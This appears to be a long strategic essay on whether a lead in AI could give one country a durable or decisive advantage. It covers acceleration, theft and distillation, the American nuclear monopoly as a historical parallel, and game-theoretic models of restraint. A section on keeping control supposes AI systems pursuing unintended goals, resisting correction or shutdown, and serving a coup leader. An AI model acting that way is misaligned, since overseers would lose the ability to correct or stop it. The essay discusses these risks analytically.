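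AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

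Suppose a follower is three months behind and only the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. Raschka's method would show a lag of seven and a half months, because the leader passed the follower's current level that long ago. But the follower would need 15 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. The method therefore understates the time needed to catch up with a leader that is accelerating. If the same tools doubled the follower's pace too, the gap in ability would not grow.

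Even continued acceleration is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep speeding up by itself. He notes that Anthropic doubled its pace before running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the most sceptical views, but a shortage could still slow the company later. Nearly all of the 100-fold gaps in Sytsma's simulations depended on a technology gap that widened by itself, so this uncertainty matters greatly for his results.

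### How followers catch up

Publication is the easiest route, because followers can read a leader's papers and anyone can use open weights. But weights don't include everything a developer needs to build the next model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The leading American companies could largely close this route by publishing less, and they already keep the weights of their best models private. Anthropic also censored parts of METR's report that "could accelerate other AI developers".

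Followers can also train their models on a rival's output, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that one developer had done this through ordinary paid access. They also cite an argument that advancing AI is harder than catching up, because extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns and the follower can learn from the leader's models. The leader could make distillation harder by refusing suspicious customers or watching for unusually large numbers of questions. It could stop distillation almost completely by keeping its best model for its own use, but it would lose the income from selling access.

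Theft could erase a lead much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no AI company can currently prevent a capable state from stealing its weights. They describe a five-level security scale whose highest level would protect a company against the top-priority operations of the best-equipped states. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months of quick fixes. A competitor with the skill to run and improve a stolen model could therefore catch up repeatedly, and no one would get far enough ahead for a decisive advantage.

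This argument depends on repeated theft. A stolen model stops improving unless the thief improves it, while the leader continues to develop better models. A follower that stole a new model every six months and added nothing of its own would be level with the leader after each theft and six months behind just before the next. At the current pace, the leader's advantage in task length would grow from nothing to a factor of 3.2 between thefts. If the leader greatly improved its security after one theft, that theft would help the follower only for a while, unless the stolen model could speed up the follower's research.

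Knowledge also spreads when researchers move. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. A researcher who changes employers or goes home may know which experiments failed, and that knowledge could save a rival months of work. The United States could make such moves harder, but strict rules might also drive away foreign researchers its companies need.

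The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, expects leaks to shrink once AI does the research. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress could let one project pull decisively ahead. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that no country managed this during the Industrial Revolution because spies had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company could keep its ideas to itself, and its rivals might have only a few years or months to steal them.

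Kokotajlo has since added that the number of people who know the important secrets could fall almost to zero. A human spy could not join a research team made up of AI systems in a data centre, and the company's superior AI would also make the company harder to hack. Copying might also be too slow. If the leader were advancing 100 times as fast as people do today, a rival that took three months to copy a product would end up with technology 25 years out of date, measured at today's pace of progress.

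Davidson disagrees about copying. He expects followers to have powerful AI too, and copying gives them clues that the inventor did not have. He also suspects that much less diffusion happens through spies and hackers than through publication and sales. Kokotajlo replies that during an intelligence explosion, even AI that is only six months behind could be far slower at copying.

Kokotajlo's point about secrecy is stronger for ideas than for weights, because a thief can copy a model that no human understands. The leader would need to secure its weights before AI took over most of the research, since a rival that stole the model then could use it to automate its own research. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about how long good security takes, a company that started securing its weights only once its research sped up might be too late.

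Followers can also discover the same methods independently. Anthropic gave few outsiders access to Mythos, so Zhipu had little opportunity to train on its answers. Zhipu still produced a model with similar hacking abilities within months. It may have learned from other American models, and the public evidence does not show how much it discovered itself. Anthropic had also said publicly that such a model was possible. A leader that kept quiet about its successes would give away fewer hints, but secrecy cannot stop a capable competitor from rediscovering an idea. Beyond secrecy, the leader could only try to limit the people and computing power its competitors can use for research.

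### Computing power

Computing power spreads more slowly than ideas or model weights because a country needs chips, buildings and electricity to add more. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. American export controls also make advanced chips harder to buy.

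The computing power that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and the two countries kept their shares, China would need a little over two years to add computing power as fast as the United States does today. By this measure China is years behind, although its public models are only months behind.

Even if a follower stole the leader's best model, with a seventh of the computing power it could run only about a seventh as many copies. If research labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, having a seventh of each would mean the follower found new methods at a seventh of the leader's speed. The effect should be smaller today because human researchers still do some of the work, but it would grow as AI replaced them.

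National totals exaggerate the disadvantage of any one Chinese developer. If four American companies shared their country's 72 per cent equally, each would have 18 per cent of the world's new computing power, less than twice China's total. China could try to close most of that gap by giving all its chips to one project, but it would have to take them from everyone else. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power. Diffusion may be making up for the shortage. If so, a leader that blocked it would gain more from its chips than it does now.

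### Signs that leads are becoming durable

A longer lag on private tests would be good evidence of a durable lead if it persisted through several releases by both countries. A single large gap could just mean the follower was about to release its next model. The trend so far is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, while AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed.

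The next ability that a leader restricts will be a clearer test of how long leads last. Zhipu produced a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos about five months after Anthropic's announcement. If several well-equipped rivals tried to match a new ability and failed for a year, abilities would be spreading much less readily than before. At the current pace, the leader's AI would also be able to do tasks ten times as long as theirs could.

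METR's estimate for Anthropic would be more informative alongside a similar estimate for a Chinese developer. If AI had doubled the pace at both companies, it would not by itself widen the gap between them. If only the leading company had sped up, its advantage could grow long before the difference appeared in public models. Evaluators would need access to both companies' internal models, and figures for the computing power each used, to distinguish a lasting advantage from a larger budget.

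User feedback might also help a leader stay ahead, because rivals cannot download it. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback. It attributes the long-term gap largely to economics, because developers need revenue to pay for further investment. Growing leads in both revenue and performance on customers' actual work would fit this explanation better than a high benchmark score at launch.

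A leader could also prolong its advantage by raising its security to level four or five, publishing less, and keeping its best models for its own research. Rivals would notice some of these steps before they could measure any effect on the gap. They might not know why the leader took them, since a company worried about criminals or accidents would have reason to do much the same.

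## Turning a lead into control over a rival

A better AI model doesn't by itself give one country power over another. The leading country would have to use the model to design something that gave it an advantage, such as a weapon, then produce it in quantity and get its armed forces to use it well. It would have to make a threat that the rival believed and gave in to, then enforce the outcome for as long as it wanted control to last. Throughout, it would have to keep control of its own AI.

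If each of these seven steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all seven would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a power seeking a prize worth 100 would hold back if it put its chance of winning below about 20 per cent, so a government that felt fairly confident about every step would find the whole attempt barely worthwhile. But the chances are probably not independent. AI that could run a factory without people might also be able to run an army, so one advance could remove several obstacles.

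### From a design to a usable weapon

AI seems likely to speed up design more than any later step. Pruet and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who imagined a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing, cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science if good predictions kept researchers attached to wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but note very few studies have measured how much AI speeds up science.

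A design then has to become a product. Fearon expects this to be slow because it depends on many people who have conflicting interests and who each know things the others don't. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he adds that even if an AI system had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, the armed forces would face thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in war.

Fearon argues that some of the resulting trouble is unavoidable, however clever the adviser, because group decisions have limits that no AI can overcome, just as none can exceed the speed of light. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of modest conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule other than dictatorship will sometimes let people gain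 by misstating what they want.

The theorems rule out a perfect procedure, but they don't establish how badly an organisation must perform. Every army and company has faced the same limits, and some have worked far better than others. The theorems also matter less if an organisation's members all want the same thing. AI systems that all pursued one commander's goals would have little to disagree about, and both theorems allow an exception for dictatorship.

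Robots could likewise reduce the need for human factory workers, but existing factories would have to build the first generation. This obstacle would therefore be greatest at the start, when the leader had the least to gain from its lead.

Faster production would also give the rival less warning. Suppose a new weapon takes three years to design and another seven to build factories, produce it and train people to use it. If AI did the design work instantly, seven years would remain. A follower that was six months behind in AI but could build just as fast would have its own version six months after the leader. If robots then cut the seven years to about eight months for both, the leader would still be alone with the weapon for six months, but the follower would have had about eight months to prepare for it instead of seven years. Faster production lengthens the leader's advantage only if the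 follower can't speed up as much, but it leaves less time for countermeasures in either case.

### Whether armed forces can absorb AI

The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared AI to a feast in front of someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but did not believe it at a gut level. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Many of these people have tried to change large organisations themselves, so their testimony deserves weight, but it doesn't establish how long the delay in adoption would be.

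Computing power can also be outside a government's control when the government needs it. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to bring its computing power into national use after deciding to do so. A large advantage spread across private companies might be of little help in a crisis against a rival that had already connected its computers to its armed forces. By this measure, the American lead in chips could be less useful than it looks.

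Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more generally that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Running a military campaign is also an open-ended task, and a general rarely gets to try the same campaign twice.

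They call the opposing view technological determinism. Its adherents expect superintelligence to remove such bottlenecks, so they see little point in studying them. In a military version of this view, AI systems would plan the operations, drive the vehicles and repair the equipment, leaving few soldiers to retrain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AGI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

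Kapoor and colleagues treat the bottlenecks as changeable. They identify slow clinical trials as the obstacle, then ask how drug testing could become faster. A government that believed it was in a decisive race would have an unusually strong reason to ask how its armed forces could move faster, and it could waive rules that it would keep in peacetime. The delays that Danzig and others describe may therefore be longer than those in an emergency.

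Even an army that had integrated AI might find conquest difficult. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers must cross open ground, exposed to more accurate fire. He also thinks that if both sides could hack each other's military systems, each would trust its own less, which might make starting a war less tempting. If the leader alone had this ability, it could gain a great deal, at least for a while. Fearon thinks an early advantage in AI might be enough to take territory of marginal value, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but not the core territory of a nuclear power.

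### Getting a rival to obey

A threat works only if the rival knows enough to be afraid, but that knowledge may also help the rival find a countermeasure. A leader could safely reveal a fleet of missile interceptors that would take years to match, but if it revealed a flaw that its AI had found in the rival's command network, the rival would fix it.

The leader's own government would have to believe in the weapon too. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts he would accept this without question, or be sure enough to order an attack that nobody could test beforehand.

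Superior technology may also fail to make a rival obey once fighting has begun. Winter-Levy points out in the same interview that the United States lost to its opponents in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite unquestionable technological dominance over both. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, which would have given it a further reason to resist.

AI might help the leader get its way by planning further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several decisions later. They give rearranging supply lines as a classic example. If the leader's AI could reliably look ten decisions ahead and the follower's only five, the leader could set traps that the follower could not see. This advantage could win battles or negotiations without any new weapon. It would help less if the rival faced a simple choice, such as whether to surrender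 or to threaten nuclear war.

Enforcement would be the longest step. Suppose the leader won control but had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it, through a revolt, a secret weapons programme or a change of mind at home. Its chance of still being in control after 20 years would be about 36 per cent. To have an even chance of keeping control for 50 years, it would need to keep the yearly risk below about 1.4 per cent.

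AI could make a defeated country easier to monitor. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent. A victor could use the same tools abroad, with far fewer soldiers than past occupations needed. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because its public grew tired of the wars, and an occupation run by machines might not arouse the same opposition. This step has the least evidence either way, because no country has tried to use AI to control another major power.

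### Keeping control of the winning system

A leader could overcome every other obstacle and end the contest with its rival, yet fail to win because it had lost control of the AI that helped it. The system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might no longer be able to correct it or shut it down.

Racing makes this more likely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that companies already do. A government could speed up the other steps by replacing factory managers, staff officers or soldiers with AI, but each replacement would add to the danger by giving the AI more power and leaving fewer people who could refuse a bad order.

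Even a small chance of losing control could make the attempt a mistake. Suppose again that dominance is worth 100, and that losing control is worth minus 1,000, the figure used earlier for nuclear retaliation. A leader that was certain of succeeding at every other step should still hold back if it saw more than about a 6.6 per cent chance of losing control. If losing control were worth zero instead, the leader could accept a chance of up to about 72 per cent. A government's willingness to race should therefore depend heavily on how bad it thinks losing control would be, as well as how likely.

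Those who favour racing have an answer to this. Aschenbrenner hopes that automated researchers will help solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down while they worked on it. A leader that slowed down would have less of its lead left for disarming or outgrowing its rival. If it were only a few months ahead, it might have to choose between solving the control problem and overcoming its rival.

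The AI could also remain under human control but obey the wrong people. Fearon cites a study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson and two colleagues, who warn that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps with robot and drone armies. This loyalty would remove the conflicts that Fearon expects to slow an organisation down, and the leader would not need to persuade anyone else. Officials who helped their country win might lose their own power, which gives them a reason unrelated to the rival to oppose the attempt.

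### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of these steps is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from its first detonation on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. Its leaders knew beforehand that the monopoly would be temporary. In April 1945, Secretary of War Stimson told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) that no other country could reach the same position for some years. But he considered it practically certain that the United States could not stay there alone indefinitely, and pointed out that many scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process.

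American experts gave widely different forecasts of how long the US nuclear monopoly would last, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
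| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 and August 1949 | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its last forecast five days before the Soviet test. Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks.

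Gordin, a historian of science, finds that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and so were less accurate. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war expected a Soviet bomb in about five years. Many forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years passed.

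The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. Steury describes reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, that was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use outside a nuclear programme, and analysts calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They discounted the figure because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore.

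Gordin notes that predicting when the Soviets would get the bomb was easier than predicting when AGI will arrive, since the Americans had one rival to watch and had already built the weapon themselves. A leader in AI could misjudge its lead just as badly. In the 1940s, overestimating the lead may have helped restraint, because a government that expects its advantage to last until 1953 has less reason to use it in 1947.

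### Who wanted to strike first

Some senior American officers supported attacking the Soviet Union while it had no atomic bomb. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes a secret memorandum by Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had no objection to "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs". In December 1947, the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests, which Ofstie advised, urged the country to reconsider what counted as aggression and to have its armed forces ready to take the offensive before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change, and they marked the relevant paragraphs in the copy of the board's report they sent him.

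The most public calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview. The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

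Truman rejected preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman's later account makes American policy in these years sound more like deterrence than it was, since military planners were preparing to win a war. But preventive war never became official policy, which Gentile attributes partly to the belief that America should not strike first. Winter-Levy adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

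They also had little reason to think an attack would work. In May 1949, a military committee reported on the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will, and warned that it might unite the population against the United States. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, writes that the committee did not think the bombing would defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into the war plan they approved that December. They expected the Western allies to lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in the Second World War.

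The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate before it had an atomic bomb, because its army could overrun Western Europe, which the United States wanted to protect. The Joint Chiefs still believed in 1950 that the Soviet army could do this, according to the National Security Council's policy paper *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (NSC 68).

That paper also described an opportunity that would soon end. The National Security Council estimated that within four years the Soviet Union would be able to seriously damage vital centres of the United States in a surprise attack. The paper listed war as one of four possible courses of action but recommended a rapid military build-up instead, which Truman carried out after the Korean War began.

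### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and that no great power be able to veto punishments for violations. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. By the end of the year there was little prospect of agreement.

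Each side was asking the other to go first and trust it to follow. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. This commitment problem was worse because the United States could stop sharing knowledge if the deal collapsed but could not take back what it had already shared. In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, an earlier American study on which Baruch drew, Oppenheimer (1946) described knowledge as part of the monopoly and recognised that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's programme.

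American officials considered what to do with their own weapons during the talks. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, assumed in November 1945 that the country would go on making at least the explosive material, which might later fuel power stations. In October 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman analysed whether to stop making bombs altogether, but the United States kept building them. According to *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012), he warned that a well-publicised halt would damage international relations if the United States later reversed it.

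A better offer might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union.

### What the monopoly won from Moscow

The American atomic monopoly produced few visible Soviet concessions. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, finds that Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to put pressure on him and decided not to give in, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". The Americans hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but the Soviets took a harder line because Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

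Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union in these years. His most open use of the bomb in diplomacy was to send B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. The bombers could not carry atomic weapons because they had not been modified to do so. Stalin kept up the blockade until May 1949, by which time an airlift had supplied the city for almost eleven months.

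Holloway does think the bomb made Stalin more cautious about starting a war, though also less willing to bargain. He also thinks it gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The monopoly seems to have helped prevent Soviet moves that might have led to war, but it did much less to make Moscow give up anything it already held.

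### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies inside the American project supplied important information about how to build a bomb. Steury adds that Soviet scientists benefited from published material, from German specialists and from knowing that a bomb was possible. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it in his forecasts.

Information alone could not have produced a bomb. The difficulties Groves expected, including a shortage of uranium and a ruined industrial base, slowed the Soviet programme more than the physics did. Holloway notes that the test came 20 months after the Soviet government's target date. Gordin thinks Groves and others failed to consider Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy towards the bomb. Stalin could sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population without facing unrest, and he took heavy industry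 from Central and Eastern Europe.

The Soviet bomb project bears on the claim that organisations set the pace. It faced the same kinds of obstacle that might slow an AI leader, and a sufficiently determined government overcame them in four years. A leader that relied on its rival's poor factories and institutions to preserve its lead could repeat Groves's mistake. But Stalin's methods could not remove every delay, and the United States had time to build more bombs in the meantime.

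The Soviet Union also tried to control what its rival knew. In 1947 its foreign minister hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which Gordin interprets as an attempt to deter an American attack. After its first test, in 1949, it said nothing, in case the news provoked an attack before it had built a stockpile. The National Security Archive suggests instead that Moscow did not want to give the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. An American weather plane picked up signs of the test within days, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

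### Superiority after 1949

The United States was still far ahead after its nuclear monopoly ended. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December 1949, according to Holloway. Yet a month later Stalin told North Korea's leader he would help with an attack on the South. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to this decision than the Soviet bomb, which had hardly changed the nuclear balance. American superiority did not prevent the invasion or stop China from entering the war later that year, though some Chinese leaders had feared a nuclear attack.

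American officials repeatedly studied using the bomb in Korea and found reasons against it. There were few good targets, an attack on China might widen the war, and the European allies were strongly opposed. Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to consider it, and in March 1953 he told his advisers that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on nuclear weapons. He later claimed that his threats had brought about the armistice that July. Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, gives more weight to Stalin's death in March.

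The United States then tried to regain a larger lead with the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the CIA's historians counted nine months until the Soviet Union followed. Holloway classes that Soviet device as an intermediate type and dates the first true equivalent to November 1955, three years after the American test. Whether the lead was nine months or three years made little practical difference, because even a small Soviet force could do terrible damage. In 1954 Winston Churchill wrote that four or five of the new bombs would kill several million people in London. Holloway finds that by the mid-1950s the leaders on both sides considered nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the other side did too.

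Analysts still disagree about whether superiority ever brings political gains. Those who think it does cite four later crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the border conflict between the Soviet Union and China in 1969. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that they confuse preventing a catastrophe with extracting concessions.

### Was the monopoly ever decisive?

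The American nuclear monopoly can be read as evidence against a last period for restraint. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon in history and knew that this would not last, yet it held back even though senior officers wanted to use the opportunity. On this reading, a lack of political will can restrain a state however powerful its weapons are.

The other reading is that the United States never had a decisive advantage to give up. Its arsenal grew slowly at first, its own planners did not think the bomb could win a war, and the Soviet army could have taken much of Europe in response. Under the earlier formula, a government that saw almost no chance of a quick victory would have held back with or without scruples, so American restraint is poor evidence of how much scruples mattered.

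The second reading fits the military documents better. It also makes the atomic monopoly a weaker test of what a government would do if it expected to win permanently. But the officers who urged a first strike knew or could have known the bomb's limits, and some of them wanted war anyway. Truman's objections were not only about the likely result, so scruples probably contributed to his restraint, though nobody can tell how much.

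The American atomic monopoly is a better test of whether a technological lead makes a rival obey. The United States built the bomb, but it was slow to produce more and to prepare its bombers. It made no explicit threats, and the Soviet Union became more stubborn. AI might shorten the production delay without changing whether a rival responds as Stalin did.

Later years don't provide the missing test either, because as American weapons became powerful enough to destroy the Soviet Union, Soviet weapons became able to reach American allies and then American cities. For a power leading in AI to face a choice that Truman and Eisenhower never had, it would have to gain a decisive advantage before its rival could retaliate, and its own generals would have to believe that it had.

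## Which beliefs would give restraint an end date

A government in an AI race would have to rely on forecasts to decide whether to keep or abandon restraint, because the weapon would not yet exist. Truman and his officers, by contrast, disagreed about a weapon they already had. Six beliefs would matter most, and they would affect the leader and the follower in the race differently.

| Belief | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
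|---|---|---|
| A win would be permanent | It has no later retaliation to fear | It would have no chance to recover |
| The win is near and its date is fairly clear | It has little future cooperation left to lose | It has less time to build defences, but knows how long it can wait |
| One power is likely to get there first | A long lead leaves room to slow down, while a narrow one adds pressure | It may race if it could overtake, and sabotage or bargain if it could not |
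| A lead would bring control over the loser | The prize is larger | Nuclear weapons no longer seem to offer enough protection |
| The winner would keep control of its AI | Racing seems less dangerous | It fears the leader's intentions; if it doubts this belief, it also fears an accident |
| The other side believes these things too | It expects sabotage, so it may slow down, hide or hurry | It expects the leader to race, so it has reason to act early |

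The same forecast can restrain the leader and alarm the follower, because the leader is considering a possible gain and the follower a possible loss. Suppose both governments put the leader's chance of winning for good at one in ten. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 100, a power would hold back if it put its chance of winning below about 20 per cent, so the leader would not try. The follower would still see some risk of losing everything, and it could not be sure that the leader thought the odds were too low.

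### How fear of losing weakens restraint

In that example, cooperation was worth 30 to each power because neither expected the other to win while restraint lasted. Suppose instead that one power thinks its rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning outright in each round of restraint, which would leave the first power with nothing. The rival might be secretly cheating, or its companies might produce a decisive system sooner than expected.

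The power still earns 3 in the current round, but a payoff one round away is now worth only 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of its face value. Cooperation is now worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. A bid for dominance is still worth 14 + 81*q*, where *q* is the power's own chance of success. Restraint now holds only if *q* is below about 2 per cent, down from about 20 per cent.

Fear of the rival has removed most of the power's reason to wait, although the prize is no larger and the power is no more likely to win it. If the power put the rival's chance of winning above about 13 per cent a round, it would do better to defect even if it had no chance of winning itself.

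This result assumes that the 10 per cent danger of a rival's win disappears as soon as a power starts racing. That might be true if the power sabotaged the rival's data centres, or if two racers of equal strength kept each other from getting far ahead. But a power that only built its own AI faster might not reduce the rival's chance of winning. If the danger continued, a failed bid would lead to an open race worth about 5.3 instead of 10, and restraint would hold up to a chance of about 8 per cent.

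| Rival's chance of winning each round | Value of cooperation | Restraint holds up to this chance of success, if racing removes the danger | The same limit, if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 27.5 | 17% | 18% |
| 5% | 20.7 | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 15.8 | 2% | 8% |
| 15% | 12.8 | Restraint fails | 5% |

Fear therefore gives a power more reason to sabotage its rival than to race against it. Racing might even increase the danger by provoking the rival to try harder. If the rival's chance doubled to 20 per cent a round once both were racing, restraint would hold for chances up to about 9 per cent.

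The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the loser kept a nuclear force that could survive an attack and strike back, and could still count on 1 a round, cooperation would be worth about 20.5, and restraint would hold at any chance up to about 8 per cent even if racing removed the danger. Such a force would thus reduce the follower's fear as well as the leader's temptation.

One side's fear can also weaken the other's restraint. A leader with no plan to dominate anyone would still have to expect sabotage if it knew the follower feared such a plan. It might then hide its work or hurry to finish, and the follower could take either as confirmation of its fears.

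### What a date changes

A known date can give the follower a reason to wait. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will win at the end of the tenth round, but can reliably prevent this by sabotage at any time before then. If it sabotages the leader today, it gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. If it cooperates for nine rounds and sabotages the leader in the tenth, its total is about 23.8. Fear of the leader's win would therefore not by itself lead the follower to act early, although a leader that foresaw the sabotage might strike in the ninth round, and backward induction would then apply.

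The follower would act sooner if it expected sabotage to become harder. With three rounds left, waiting until the last one is better only if sabotage would still have at least a 58 per cent chance of working then. The leader could push the chance below that level by burying its data centres. The follower would also act sooner if it were unsure which round was the last, because it might wait too long.

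Pruet and colleagues argue in their paper for OpenAI that a country is less likely to attack pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. They imagine two countries, one permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. If abrupt gains quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower may expect waiting to be worse than the war it would start by attacking.

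Their conclusion depends on how much the follower would lose and how suddenly. An abrupt gain that left the follower's nuclear forces intact might not justify an attack, but a gradual one could if it would eventually leave the follower defenceless. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. A follower could be close behind a rival with such AI on most measures and still fear a sudden loss in one important area.

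### A race that disaster does not deter

An AI system that escaped human control could harm winner and loser alike, so fear of disaster might seem likely to restrain both. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. In this model, two powers race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe, and the first mover gains *V* while the other power gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

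first mover: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

other power: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a power compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large the disaster is.

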